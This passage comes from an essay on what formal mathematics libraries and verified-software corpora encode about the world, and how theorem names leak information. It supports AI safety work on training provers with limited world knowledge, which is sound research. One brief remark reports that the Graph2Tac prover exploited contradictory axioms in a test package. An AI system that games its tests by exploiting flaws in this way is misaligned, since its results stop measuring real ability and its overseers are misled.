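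The units also reflect human eyesight. The luminous efficacy applies to light with a frequency of 540 × 10¹² hertz, close to the green that human eyes see best in daylight. The international system has a base unit for luminous intensity, the candela, only because people care how bright a light looks to them. *Lean4Physics* (2025), whose library is also called PhysLib, starts from the same seven base units, including the candela.

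Other people have also written systems of units. When Walck (2025) asked about one for teaching in *physical units*, a thread on the Lean community's chat, the mathematician Terence Tao replied that he had made one for fun. A training set that gathers many repositories could therefore contain the same human conventions several times, under different names each time.

### One inequality in two libraries

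Mathlib contains a theorem from the foundations of quantum mechanics. Suppose two distant laboratories each receive one particle of a pair and choose between two measurements on it, and every measurement gives +1 or −1. Write the results as *A*₀ and *A*₁ in one laboratory and *B*₀ and *B*₁ in the other, and consider

S = A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁.

If each particle carried results for its two possible measurements from the start, *S* could never exceed 2. This bound is the Clauser–Horne–Shimony–Holt (CHSH) inequality. Quantum mechanics allows an average of up to 2√2, or about 2.83, a bound known as Tsirelson's inequality.

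Mathlib's *The Clauser-Horne-Shimony-Holt inequality and Tsirelson's inequality* gives the physics in its docstrings. According to these, the four symbols stand for observables, the laboratories are too far apart to influence each other, and the result rules out describing quantum mechanics with local hidden variables, such as predetermined measurement results carried by the particles. The names add the initials CHSH and Boris Tsirelson's surname.

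The formal content is purely algebraic and doesn't mention laboratories. It concerns four elements of an algebra, each of which gives 1 when multiplied by itself and equals its own adjoint (a generalisation of the complex conjugate). Each *A* commutes with each *B*, so their order of multiplication doesn't matter. If the whole algebra is commutative, the proof takes two steps. It first shows that *P* = 2 − *S* satisfies *P*² = 4*P*. Then, since *P* is a quarter of its own square, which cannot be negative here, *S* is at most 2. Without commutativity, the bound rises to 2√2, and the proof writes 2√2 − *S* as a sum of squares.

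Both inequalities would hold in any universe. In experiments, measurements give averages above 2, so the commutative case doesn't describe nature. No formal statement in the file records that. Echenim, Mhalla and Mori (2023) do make a direct claim about the world, but in English. In the abstract of *The CHSH inequality*, an entry in Isabelle's archive, they report that Alain Aspect used the inequality to show experimentally that Einstein's hypothesis of local hidden variables was wrong.

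The Isabelle entry also has more physics in its formal part. Echenim's *Theory Tsirelson* builds on density matrices and projective measurements, the standard mathematical descriptions of quantum states and measurements on them. Mathlib's file avoids this machinery to have fewer dependencies. The preference for general statements thus removed most of the physics from the formal content, although nobody set out to remove it.

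### Voters, bidders and God

Formalized economics and ethics look like better places to find out about people. But the people in these files have very few properties.

In Tobias Nipkow's Isabelle proof of Arrow's theorem, a voter is an element of a finite set and a vote is a ranking of the alternatives. The theorem is about rules that combine the voters' rankings into one. If there are at least three alternatives, the rule follows any unanimous preference, and its order of two alternatives depends only on how the voters order those two, then there is one voter whose ranking always becomes the result. Arrow called that voter a dictator, but with the names changed, the theorem would be about functions on rankings and would apply equally well to combining the results of several search engines. The definitions assume that each voter can rank all the alternatives consistently, but this is not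 a formal claim about real people, who often can't.

Auctions are a more substantial case because an auction consists of its rules. Caminati, Kerber, Lange and Rowat formalized the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which people can bid on combinations of goods. The auction allocates the goods so that the winning bids add up to the highest possible total. Each winner then pays the amount by which their presence reduces the total of everyone else's winning bids. If three people bid 10, 7 and 4 for a single painting, the first gets it and pays 7, because it would otherwise have gone to the person who bid 7.

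The entry proves that these rules always give a definite result, that no item goes to two people and that no price is negative. These results hold for any bids, so they require no assumption about behaviour. The better-known result, that bidders do best by bidding what the items are worth to them, does need an assumption about what bidders want. Renaming would leave the complete rules of the auction in place but remove the information that people hold auctions and that these rules are for one.

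The first welfare theorem makes stronger assumptions about people. In the Isabelle version by Parsert and Kaliszyk, everyone buys the best combination of goods they can afford, and for any combination there is a slightly different one they would like better. If markets clear under these conditions, nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. A model trained on the proof could learn this picture of a consumer, but not how well it fits real consumers, which economists still debate.

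Krippendorf and colleagues mention newer Lean libraries for economics and mathematical finance, and a few young companies exploring formalization for regulation. Formalized regulations could be much more informative than the auction, because a faithful formal version of a rule that is in force accurately describes an institution, whether or not anyone labels it as a description.

Two philosophical entries come closer to making direct claims about the world. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo formalized Gödel's ontological argument, which starts from axioms about "positive" properties, defines God as a being that has all of them, and concludes that God necessarily exists. They state the assumptions as Isabelle axioms, so the conclusion appears without conditions. Without the names "God" and "positive", the conclusion establishes only that something has every property to which a certain predicate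 applies. The entry uses Dana Scott's version of the axioms. Gödel's own version turned out to be contradictory, so any statement can be proved from it.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalized the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. One premise is that agents need freedom and well-being to act. This is a substantive claim, but it applies to any purposive agent and contains nothing specifically human. None of these entries contains the kind of knowledge Kumar and Garrabrant worried about, such as what flatters people or what they tend to overlook.

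### Programs that people actually use

In verified software, the theorem is usually about one particular program, so the formal content has to include that program or a model of it. For the seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, a tool translates the C source code into Isabelle, and the main theorem is that the translated code does only what a more abstract specification allows. In 2009, Klein and colleagues reported about 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. The theorem holds only if the hardware works as modelled, among other assumptions. Even with every name replaced, the proof files contain the kernel's working logic, including its system calls and memory management.

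CompCert, a verified compiler in Rocq, contains formal definitions of most of the C language and of the assembly languages of several processor families. It includes a proof that a compiled program behaves as its source code specifies. Krippendorf and colleagues also mention proofs about floating-point arithmetic in commercial processors, written in ACL2, an older proof assistant. CompCert and the ACL2 proofs are a bigger problem than anything in the physics libraries for anyone who wants to keep information about real computers from a prover.

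Cedar, an Amazon Web Services language for writing access policies, has a formal model in Lean. Cedar allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and no policy forbids it. Amazon has published this openly, so the formal model reveals no secrets, but a formal-only prover would still gain an accurate description of how a widely used security system makes decisions.

Some numbers in formal proofs also reflect how cryptography is used. The prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19 appears repeatedly in verified cryptography because Daniel Bernstein chose it for a fast encryption method that is now common on the internet. Fiat-Crypto, a Rocq project, generates verified code for arithmetic with this prime, and Google's Chrome uses the code.

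Perhaps the most relevant formal content for AI safety is Lawrence Paulson's work on security protocols, which comes with Isabelle. The agents in his models are a server, friends and a spy. Honest agents send only the messages that the protocol prescribes. The spy sees all traffic and may send any message it can build from what it has seen. The collection includes a flawed version of the Needham–Schroeder protocol, in which the spy can impersonate another agent, and the corrected version. The definitions, not the comments, contain this very simplified form of deception. If somebody renamed `Spy` to `t7`, the files would still describe one participant who needn't follow the rules and who profits from what the others believe.

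### One processor instruction, bit by bit

Among formalized subjects, processor models describe the world most literally. An instruction set is the list of instructions a processor can execute and what each one does. Sail is a language for specifying instruction sets precisely, and its tools can translate these specifications into definitions for Isabelle, Rocq and other proof assistants. The Sail model of Arm's processors comes from Arm's machine-readable specification. RISC-V International, which maintains the open RISC-V instruction set, has adopted the Sail model as the set's formal specification.

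Take the RISC-V instruction `div x5, x6, x7`. It divides the number in register 6 by the number in register 7 and puts the result in register 5. (Registers are the small stores in which a processor keeps the numbers it is working on.) In memory the instruction is a row of 32 bits:

| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0000001 | Multiplication and division group |
| 00111 | Divisor in register 7 |
| 00110 | Number to divide in register 6 |
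| 100 | Signed division |
| 00101 | Result goes to register 5 |
| 0110011 | Arithmetic between registers |

The model first matches the bits against its patterns to identify the instruction. For a 64-bit processor it then does the following.

1. It reads registers 6 and 7 as whole numbers that may be negative.
2. If the divisor is 0, it sets the result to −1. Otherwise it divides and rounds towards zero, so that −7 divided by 2 gives −3.
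3. It checks whether the result fits into 64 bits. The only case that doesn't is −2⁶³ divided by −1, which should be 2⁶³, one more than the largest number available. The model gives −2⁶³ instead.
4. It writes the result to register 5 and moves on to the next instruction.

Mathematics doesn't determine what a chip should do when it divides 7 by 0, so chip designers have to choose. RISC-V chips return −1, Arm's 64-bit processors return 0, and Intel's stop with an error. Lean's own division also gives 0, because a Lean function needs a value for every input. Nobody could deduce the RISC-V answer from first principles, so a model that has learned it has learned a fact about a design that real chips follow.

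All of it survives renaming. If `div` were replaced by `t1` and the register names by other tokens, the definition would still determine what a RISC-V chip does when it reads those 32 bits. The definition also relates to the world differently than a law of physics does. Physicists would give up a formalized law of motion if measurements disagreed with it, but if a RISC-V chip returned 0 here, its makers would have to fix the chip.

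The model still doesn't specify how long a division takes or how much power it uses, and some real attacks work by measuring these. It also doesn't record that anyone has built such a chip. A formal-only prover could learn the whole instruction set without learning that it runs on a processor itself, or on which kind.

### Which subjects a filter could drop

Most of this content is easy to avoid because it isn't in Mathlib, which is nearly all pure mathematics. Even in the *TheoremGraph* dataset, which also draws on other Lean libraries, the physics library supplies only about 2% of the declarations. seL4, CompCert, Cedar and the Sail models have their own repositories, so a training set won't contain them unless its builders add those repositories.

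Within a collection, the folders help less reliably.

| Collection | Where the worldly content is | What a filter by folder or topic would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | A few scattered files | The CHSH file, which is under `Algebra/Star` |
| Physlib | Folders for each branch of physics, with separate parts for quantum information and lightly reviewed work | Prompts and other text in the maintenance scripts |
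| Archive of Formal Proofs | One folder per entry, with topic labels | Physics and economics, which the archive lists under mathematics |

Keeping only the Archive's mathematics entries would therefore keep the auctions and much of the physics, so a filter would have to use the finer labels beneath that heading. Dropping all of computer science would remove too much, because many of the Archive's articles concern algorithms, and a proof that a sorting method works usually describes no actual machine. Removing all of PhysLean would likewise lose the general lemmas about derivatives in its `Mathematics` folder, which contain no physics. Other files may also depend on the ones removed, as Echenim's file does on an earlier one about measurements.

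Filtering gets harder once declarations are separated from their libraries. According to PhysLean's project page, theorems from its space-time files went into miniCTX, a collection for testing provers on real projects. The Hugging Face dataset includes the original file path beside each declaration, so a filter could still remove electromagnetism by its folder name. Without that column, the filter would have to identify electromagnetism from the code.

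## Whether names say more than the statements they label

Most theorem names repeat words from the theorem's statement, so they give a model little information beyond the statement itself. The repeated words are the names of definitions, such as `Prime`, and most of the new information comes from people's choice of those names.

The evidence comes from programs that predict a theorem's name from its statement. Their designers mostly wanted to save authors the work of inventing names, which Flyspeck, a large proof project, avoided by using random letters. The programs also help measure leakage, because a name that a program can predict from the statement adds little information to it.

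### Measuring what a name adds

Conditional entropy expresses this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a name *N* and a statement *S*, the formula is

H(N | S) = −Σₛ p(s) Σₙ p(n | s) log₂ p(n | s).

Here p(s) is the probability of meeting the statement *s*, and p(n | s) is the probability that a library's authors would give it the name *n*. If the statement always determines the name, the result is 0.

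Suppose authors would call the theorem *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* `add_comm` with probability ½, and `add_symm` or `comm_add` with probability ¼ each. The name then adds ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits of information to the statement. If a famous theorem is equally likely to have any of 64 names, most of them surnames, its name adds log₂ 64 = 6 bits. If nine theorems in ten are like the addition theorem and one in ten is like the famous one, names add an average of 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.95 bits.

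Entropy measures the amount of information, regardless of its kind. Choosing between `MUL` and `MULT` can take as many bits as choosing between two surnames, although only the surnames carry information about the world.

The result also depends on the model's training data. A model trained on general text that includes Bernhard Riemann may easily predict the name `RIEMANN_MAPPING_THEOREM`, so names can appear to add less information in an experiment with that model than they would with one trained only on formal text.

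Nobody knows the true probability of a name given the statement it labels, so researchers count how often a program guesses the name correctly from the statement. A wrong guess may mean that the name contains information the statement lacks, or only that the program is weak.

### Guessing from similar theorems

In *What's in a Theorem Name?*, Aspinall and Kaliszyk (2016) tried this on the core library of HOL Light, another proof assistant. In one of their examples, their program finds the name `ADD_ASSOC` for the theorem that *m* + (*n* + *p*) = (*m* + *n*) + *p*.

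1. It breaks the statement into features. These include the constants and types in it, its subterms, and patterns, which are subterms with the names of constants blanked out. `ADD_ASSOC` has 46 features.
2. It gives rare features more weight. The complete equation has a weight of 7.82, the sign + has 2.62, and the symbol ∀, which occurs almost everywhere, has 0.03.
3. It looks for the theorems that share the most heavily weighted features. The nearest is `MULT_ASSOC`, the same law for multiplication. Of the ten nearest, eight have `ASSOC` in their names and four have `ADD`.
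4. It scores the words in the neighbours' names. Each neighbour adds its nearness, divided by the number of words in its name, to the score of every one of those words.
5. It puts the best words in order, according to where they stand in the neighbours' names. `ASSOC` comes last and `ADD` near the beginning, so the top suggestion is `ADD_ASSOC`.

Aspinall and Kaliszyk tested ten versions of the program on 2,298 statements. For each statement, the program could learn from all the others.

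| Result | Best single version | Best result from any of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Human name is the first guess | 273 (11.9%) | 336 (14.6%) |
| Human name is in places 2 to 10 | 501 (21.8%) | 728 (31.7%) |
| Right words in the wrong order | 291 (12.7%) | 271 (11.8%) |
| All the right words found, but not combined correctly | 757 (32.9%) | 632 (27.5%) |
| Some of the right words | 459 (20.0%) | 321 (14.0%) |
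| Complete failure | 17 (0.7%) | 10 (0.4%) |

According to the paper, the human name is among the top ten predictions of at least one version in over 50% of cases. Exact matches in the last column total only 46.3%, so the paper's figure apparently also includes names with the right words in the wrong order, which would bring the total to 58.1%.

The best single version includes the exact name in its ten guesses for 33.7% of the statements. Picking one of 2,298 names blindly takes 11.2 bits, and picking one from a list of ten takes at most 3.3. For about a third of the library, the statement therefore supplies most of the information in the name, even to a very simple program.

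The test was fairly easy because the training data still contained theorems similar to the one being named. When the program had to name `ADD_ASSOC`, for example, it could still use the associativity laws for integers and real numbers.

The complete failures include some traditional names. `EXCLUDED_MIDDLE` is the law that every statement is either true or false, with nothing in between. The program suggested `DISJ_THM`, a theorem about "or", which is a reasonable description of the formula. Nothing in the formula corresponds to a middle, so the human name does add information, namely what logicians call this law. Other failures may come from inconsistent naming, since the library sometimes has `MULT` where it usually has `MUL`.

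### Copying words from the statement

*Deep Generation of Coq Lemma Names Using Elaborated Terms* presents Roosterize, a program that generates lemma names with a neural network. Its main corpus contains 164,000 lines of Rocq code from four projects in the MathComp family. The network started with random weights and trained on 8,861 lemmas from this corpus, so it was a small formal-only model.

It can use three forms of a statement: the symbols as the author typed them, the syntax tree and the elaborated term. The paper illustrates the difference with a lemma about regular languages whose conclusion is

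```coq
L1 =i L2 -> nerode L2 N1
```

where `N1` has the type `mgClassifier L1`. The lemma's author called it `mg_eq_proof`, but the paper recommends `mg_eq_nerode` as closer to MathComp's conventions. Roosterize could find every part of the better name in its input. `mg` is in `mgClassifier`, and `nerode` is a definition. The typed statement has only the symbol `=i` for equality, but elaboration replaces this with the full name `eq_mem`, which supplies `eq`.

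The best version combined the typed statement with a shortened elaborated term. On 1,320 lemmas from files it had not trained on, its five guesses included the exact name 18.0% of the time. With training data from 20 related projects, that figure rose to 20.6% on the same lemmas, and the first guess was exactly right for 11.1% of them.

Roosterize has a copy mechanism that lets it take a word directly from the statement, even if the word never occurred in training. Without this mechanism, the share of first guesses that were exactly right fell from 11.1% to 1.6%. Most of its successes therefore depended on copying words from the statement.

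Exact matches underestimate how much of a name the statement contains. The researchers also ran Roosterize on PCM, a Rocq library outside the main corpus, where it matched 36 of 690 names. PCM's maintainer then spent a day on the other suggestions and commented on 150. He found 20% of these good and preferred some of them to the existing names.

| Existing name | Suggestion | Maintainer's view |
|---|---|---|
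| `supp_kfilt` | `supp_kfilter` | The suggestion is easier to read |
| `trans` | `ord_trans` | The added `ord` is useful |
| `totalP` | `ordP` | Perhaps `ord_totalP` would be better |
| `kfilter_predI` | `eq_kfilter` | The suggestion is too generic |

None of these disagreements is about a fact missing from the statement. Even `predI`, which makes `kfilter_predI` the more specific name, is a definition that appears in that lemma's statement.

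### Guessing names in Lean

*Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) included theorem naming among several tasks for training a Lean prover. The model had already been trained on a large amount of web text. The researchers tested it on about 2,800 theorems that joined Mathlib after they collected the training data. Its first guess was exactly right for 20.1% of them, and one of its sixteen guesses was right for 30.0%. These figures can't be compared directly with Roosterize's, because the libraries and their naming rules differ.

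One theorem it named correctly, `quotient_map.surjective`, states that if *f* is a `quotient_map`, then *f* is `surjective`. Both parts of the name appear in the statement.

One of its failures was on a theorem about an `ordnode`, a kind of search tree that Mathlib had added too recently to be in the training data. The correct name was `ordnode.find_min'_dual`. Although the statement contained the word `ordnode`, the model's top eight guesses all began with `ordinal`, the name of an unrelated kind of number that was in the training data.

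There seem to be no newer accuracy figures for naming Lean theorems, and current models would probably do much better. AI systems now also name theorems routinely. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) uses an AI agent to tidy up Lean code and instructs it to follow Mathlib's naming conventions, replace improvised names and avoid creative ones. If libraries written by AI follow such rules closely, their theorem names will add even less to the statements than Mathlib's do.

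### Where the words come from

All these programs read statements that already contained English names, an advantage that matters for leakage. For a theorem that prices in an auction are never negative, a program can easily arrive at `price_nonneg` if the definition is called `price`. The same program would suggest `t7_nonneg` if the definition were called `t7`, and readers wouldn't learn that the theorem is about money.

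Entropy separates the two steps. If *D* stands for the names of the definitions, *N* for the names of the theorems and *F* for the formal structure without any names, then

H(D, N | F) = H(D | F) + H(N | D, F).

The naming experiments concern the last term, what theorem names add once the definitions have names. A low value for this term does not show how much the definitions' names add.

One scheme that Aspinall and Kaliszyk tried nearly separates the two. It replaces constants with numbered placeholders before training, so `DIV_EQ_0` becomes `C0_EQ_C3`. The program then learns how authors build names, and constants from the new statement fill the placeholders.

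For `ADD_ASSOC`, this scheme's first suggestion is `+_ASSOC`. The program recognised associativity from the shape of the equation and took the plus sign from the statement. It suggested `ADD` only when it considered more than 20 neighbours. The equation's shape was enough to place the constant correctly, but the word `ADD` had to come from names people had given to other statements.

Hiding the constants in the statements had mixed effects on accuracy. In one pair of versions, it reduced the number of exact names among the top ten from 704 to 415. In another pair, which also ignored capitalization and allowed for type names that authors leave out, it raised the number from 729 to 774, the highest for any single version. So a program can name theorems well without learning what the constants are called, as long as it can copy their names at the end.

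The names of definitions are partly predictable too. In *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning*, Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban (2019) hid all symbol names in a set of Mizar problems, and their network predicted 65% of them correctly, although it had learned the possible names from other problems in the same library.

### Descriptive, attributive and domain names

Names fall into three kinds, which differ in where their words come from.

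| Kind | Examples | What a model with no other text could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | `ADD_ASSOC`, `quotient_map.surjective` | Which words go with which formal patterns |
| Attributive (after people) | `RIEMANN_MAPPING_THEOREM`, `peirce_identity` | Which results share a label |
| Domain (after things in the world) | `kineticEnergy`, `Spy` | Which labels occur together, and how the definitions relate them |

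Descriptive names are by far the most common in Mathlib, even for famous theorems. Fermat's little theorem states that if *p* is a prime and *a* is not a multiple of *p*, then *a*ᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by *p*. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) gives its Mathlib name as `ZMod.pow_card_sub_one_eq_one`, which describes the formula, where `card` is the number of elements, *p*. Fermat's surname appears in the docstring, so deleting comments would remove it without renaming the theorem.

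An attributive name adds information that the formula doesn't contain. Peirce's law is the formula ((P → Q) → P) → P, which doesn't mention the logician Charles Sanders Peirce. To a formal-only model, `peirce` would be only a label, as Euclid's name would be. If `riemann` appeared in theorems on several subjects, the model could learn that the theorems share a label, but not that one man had worked on all those subjects. Traditional names such as `EXCLUDED_MIDDLE` are similar, although they don't refer to a person.

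Naming a theorem after a person also suggests that it is well known, so Gangloff replaced theorem names with a placeholder before showing theorems to language models. He then tried to predict which theorems had docstrings that mention a result named after a person, using features such as proof length and the number of hypotheses. Given one such theorem and one other from the same field, his method ranked the first higher about 84% of the time. Some of the features came from general language models, so a formal-only model might do worse. Still, the mathematics contains much of the evidence that a theorem is important, though not the surname itself.

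Names from formalized domains matter most for safety, because they can refer to institutions and computers. The larger Roosterize corpus includes a project on robot arms called `robot`, one on a blockchain protocol called `toychain`, and one on game theory called `games`. Such words can appear far from the definitions they belong to, because in Rocq's elaborated terms each reference to a definition includes the path to its file. For example, the full name of `nerode` is `RegLang.myhill_nerode.nerode`, which contains the surnames of two mathematicians, Myhill once and Nerode twice. Roosterize removes these paths because they rarely help with naming, but a training set of raw elaborated terms would repeat them at every reference.

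Some ordinary words only look like domain names. `ring`, `field` and `filter` are mathematical objects in Mathlib, and a formal-only model's training text would not contain their everyday meanings. The model would also lack most of what a human reader associates with `Spy`. The definitions in Paulson's protocol files would still describe the spy's role if `Spy` were renamed, but the original name lets the model connect them with any comments or other projects that use the word "spy". Removing only the theorem names would preserve this connection, because `Spy` would still appear in the theorem statements.

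## How much provers lose when names and text are removed

A prover can perform almost as well without English names if it can still recognise definitions it has seen before and access the contents of new ones. Experiments with larger losses removed other information as well as the English. The effect of removing all ordinary text from training is less clear. An early language-model prover proved roughly a quarter fewer theorems without it, and the provers that do well without such text work in very narrow domains.

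A name like `Nat.mul` helps a prover in three ways. `mul` suggests multiplication to anyone who knows English. `Nat` groups the function with others on the natural numbers. And because the name is the same wherever it occurs, a prover can learn which proof steps usually work on the function, whatever the name means. Consistent renaming gives each name its own meaningless token, which stays the same throughout a corpus. This removes the English but leaves the function recognisable. Per-example renaming draws new tokens for each training example, so the prover can no longer recognise the function from one example to the next.

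### Provers that couldn't tell definitions apart

The largest reported benefit from names comes from Rocq. *Passport* (Sanchez-Stern, First and colleagues, 2022) started with three provers, ASTactic, Tac and Tok, that ignored almost everything about identifiers. Each suggests the next tactic for a given proof state, meaning the facts available at that point and the goals still to prove. A search program tries the suggestions until it completes a proof or gives up. The provers are small models trained only on Rocq proofs.

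They ignored identifiers partly by design, because of a concern that uninformative variable names such as `x` would make ASTactic worse. But Rocq has no built-in types, and even the natural numbers are a named definition. Without identifiers, a prover cannot tell *x* + *y* from *x* × *y*, because each is a definition applied to two variables.

Passport, the improved prover, receives three further kinds of information.

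| Encoding | What the prover receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The category of each identifier, and a separate tag for each common one | `exist`, which has its own specialised tactics |
| Subwords | The pieces of a name | `posnatMult` as `pos`, `nat` and `Mult` |
| Paths | The folder, file and module that contain the definition | `Nat.mul` is in the standard library, `mult_gt_0` in the current project |

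The test set had 10,782 theorems from CoqGym, a collection of 124 Rocq projects. Passport proved 29% more of them than the best of the three original provers. File paths alone produced a 12.6% gain.

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues also added the new information to each of the three provers and pooled the results. Together, the three enhanced provers proved 38% more theorems than the three originals. All six provers together proved 1,820 theorems, 45% more than the 1,259 proved by the three originals, but some of that gain comes from running more provers. Based on the 38% figure, the enhanced provers must have proved about 1,740 theorems, so the originals added only about 80.

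To a formal-only model, `Mult` is only a label, so the 29% does not measure the value of English names. If `t9` replaced `Mult` in every name that contains it, a model trained on the result could learn the same thing. The tag for `exist` would work equally well under another name, and the paths would still show which definitions belong together if the folders had numbers instead of titles. Replacing `posnatMult` and `posnatEq` with two unrelated tokens would do damage, because the names would no longer show that both concern `posnat`.

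Even variable names can be useful in this way. The researchers found that `hd` and `tl` in the training data consistently stood for the first element of a list and the rest of it. A prover can learn this without knowing that the letters abbreviate "head" and "tail".

### Removing the English only

In *Graph2Tac*, Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the effect of the English. They trained two versions of a Rocq prover, one with the names of definitions and one without. Their data came from 120 packages on subjects ranging from analysis to compilers, and they tested on whole packages kept out of training.

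1. It turns every definition and proof state into a graph. A variable becomes a link to the place that introduces it, so variables need no names.
2. Each definition in the training packages gets a vector of its own, a list of 128 numbers that training adjusts.
3. A second network learns to calculate this vector from the definition's graph. In the version with names, it also reads the full name, such as `Coq.Init.Logic.and`.
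4. When the prover meets a new definition in a test package, the second network calculates a vector for it, using the vectors of the definitions it builds on.

The main test used 2,000 theorems, with a limit of ten minutes each. The results exclude two packages, one because it replaces the standard library that a competing prover needs and the other because its axioms contain a contradiction that Graph2Tac had exploited.

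| Prover | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Graph2Tac without names | 26.1% |
| Graph2Tac with names | 24.1% |
| Graph2Tac with random vectors for new definitions | 17.4% |
| Language model reading proof states as text, with a graphics processor | 14.8% |

The version with names did slightly worse, but this is weak evidence that names do harm. The researchers trained each version only once, and training was unstable enough that they sometimes had to restart it. An early copy of the anonymous model, saved after two days of training instead of twenty, scored 26.7%. On one package, `poltac`, the version with names proved 268 of 309 theorems and the anonymous version proved 267. Blaauwbroek and colleagues suspect that names made the second network's task too easy. If so, it may have relied on the name instead of learning from the definition's content.

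The anonymous version also keeps the identity of each definition and removes only the English words. Multiplication has the same vector in every proof, so the model can learn how people use it, just as it could if the function were called `t7` throughout. The experiment is therefore a good test of consistent renaming, but it gives little evidence about renaming that changes from one example to the next.

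Information about new definitions mattered far more than names. In the third row of the table, the prover saw each new definition as a random vector, so it could recognise the definition each time it appeared but knew nothing about its content. It proved about a third fewer theorems. This version also trained without the second network, so not all of the loss is due to the random vectors. Still, the difference between the versions was largest for theorems that depended on at least ten definitions missing from the training data.

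The language model in the last row did worst, even though its input included the names. It was about the size of the smaller GPT-2 models and was trained only on Rocq data. Comparing it with Graph2Tac is not a fair test of names, because the two differ in many other ways, including speed and how they represent proofs. But having names in the input was clearly not enough to offset those differences.

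### Removing the identity as well

In another test of Graph2Tac, the researchers discarded the vectors the model had learned for known definitions and had the second network recalculate all of them. The version with names performed as well as before, but the anonymous version got worse. This shows that a prover can perform worse when it cannot distinguish between definitions.

A likely reason is that some different things have the same structure. Rocq defines the Booleans as a type with two members, `true` and `false`, which have no further content. Without names, their graphs are identical, so the network gives them the same vector.

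The confusion then spreads to other definitions. "And" returns its second input if the first is true, and otherwise returns false. If you swap true and false in that sentence, you get the definition of "or", so the network can't distinguish these two either, and a prover that confuses them will struggle. The names prevented this confusion, but any two different tokens would have done the same.

ENIGMA Anonymous (2020), by Jakubův and colleagues, is an older system designed from the start not to rely on symbols' names or any other lasting identity. It helps E, an automatic prover that repeatedly combines known facts to derive new ones, choose which fact to use next. One version describes a symbol mainly by how many inputs it takes, so addition and multiplication both become "a function of two inputs". Another represents the problem as a graph and infers how each symbol behaves from the surrounding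 formulas.

On a large set of problems from the Mizar library, ENIGMA Anonymous did about as well as guides that used symbol names, given the same time. It also solved many problems that the others did not. A similar system later worked on problems from Isabelle.

This success is consistent with the trouble with "and" and "or" because E receives each problem together with the axioms it may use, and the guide can infer from them how a nameless symbol behaves. For example, an axiom stating that multiplication distributes over addition distinguishes the two operations. A prover for Rocq or Lean usually receives only the current goal, so it must already have learned what the definitions in that goal mean.

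### Why these results disagree

The experiments started from provers with very different information.

| Prover | English words | Recognises a known definition | Sees what definitions contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport's original provers | No | No | No |
| Passport | Yes | Yes, if it is common | No |
| Graph2Tac without names | No | Yes | Yes |
| Graph2Tac with names | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ENIGMA Anonymous | No | Only within one problem | As far as the problem's axioms describe them |

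Names helped Passport a great deal because the original provers had no other way to tell definitions apart. Graph2Tac could already tell them apart and use their contents, so names could add little. The results also come from different test sets and designs, but the difference in what the provers could do without names is enough to explain why one experiment found a large gain and the other a small loss.

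Graph2Tac is the more relevant of the two for scrubbing a corpus, because the other removes the difference between addition and multiplication, which nobody would do deliberately. Graph2Tac's result suggests that the English in names could be removed from a formal-only prover without making it prove fewer theorems.

There is little evidence for current provers, though. Graph2Tac was trained on two graphics processors, and most work has since moved to large language models. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) reports that graph-based provers naturally handle renamed variables but have struggled with harder problems. A convincing test would train the same language model on three versions of one library, with the original names, with consistent renaming and with per-example renaming. No such experiment seems to have been published.

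None of these comparisons measures the effect of removing comments. Proof states contain no comments, so deleting every docstring in a library would not change the training data of provers that learn only from proof states. Deleting docstrings could matter more for language models that learn from whole files, where a comment may explain the next proof.

### Renaming theorems for models that know English

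Recent experiments mostly change the names in problems given to an already trained general model, to measure how much it relies on names when proving theorems.

Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, scrambled the names of all definitions, operators, axioms and theorems in the Natural Number Game, a teaching game in which players prove facts about the natural numbers in Lean. The game builds its own small theory from the Peano axioms, and its proofs need only a few simple tactics. Each prompt contained the scrambled definitions and earlier theorems, a list of permitted tactics and the theorem to prove.

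The scrambling had six levels, from λ = 0 for the original game to λ = 1 for completely random names. At each level, the probability of replacing a character was

P = λ²·⁵.

The program also inserted random characters with probability 0.4*P* and deleted characters with probability 0.3*P*. At λ = 0.2, *P* is about 1.8%, so `add_comm` has an 87% chance of keeping all eight of its characters unreplaced. At λ = 0.6, *P* is 28%, and most names are already hard to read.

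Each of the five models attempted all 68 problems five times at each of the six levels, for 2,040 attempts per model. Li tested whether each model's accuracy differed between levels. The p-value in the table is the probability of differences at least this large if scrambling had no effect.

| Model | Type | p-value for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.0242 |
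| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 0.0863 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.1573 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Specialised for proofs, with reasoning | 0.3077 |

Using the common significance threshold of 0.05, Li concludes that scrambling made the two general-purpose models less accurate, but not the three reasoning models. All five took significantly longer to answer.

The contrast is less clear than that summary suggests. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that a model lost nothing, and GPT-5's is not far above 0.05. Running five tests also raises the chance of a false positive. A standard correction for this lowers the threshold to 0.01, which leaves only the effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 significant. Five models are also too few to establish a general difference between types, and all of them date from 2024 or 2025.

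Part of the slowdown may come from handling the scrambled names rather than from reasoning. Language models process text in short pieces, and a string of random characters usually takes more pieces than a familiar word. The models also had to copy these strings exactly, since Lean rejects a proof with one wrong character in a name, so a model could reason correctly about the scrambled theory and still fail. Li also found that partly scrambled names sometimes did more harm than random ones, possibly because the remaining fragments of English were misleading.

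The game's logical structure stayed the same, so a model could have recognised ordinary arithmetic behind the strange names, though Li reports that no model explicitly did so. Either way, the experiment shows that strong general models can often prove theorems about definitions whose names they have never seen, but not whether a model could have learned to do this from a corpus without meaningful names.

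### When only the wording changes

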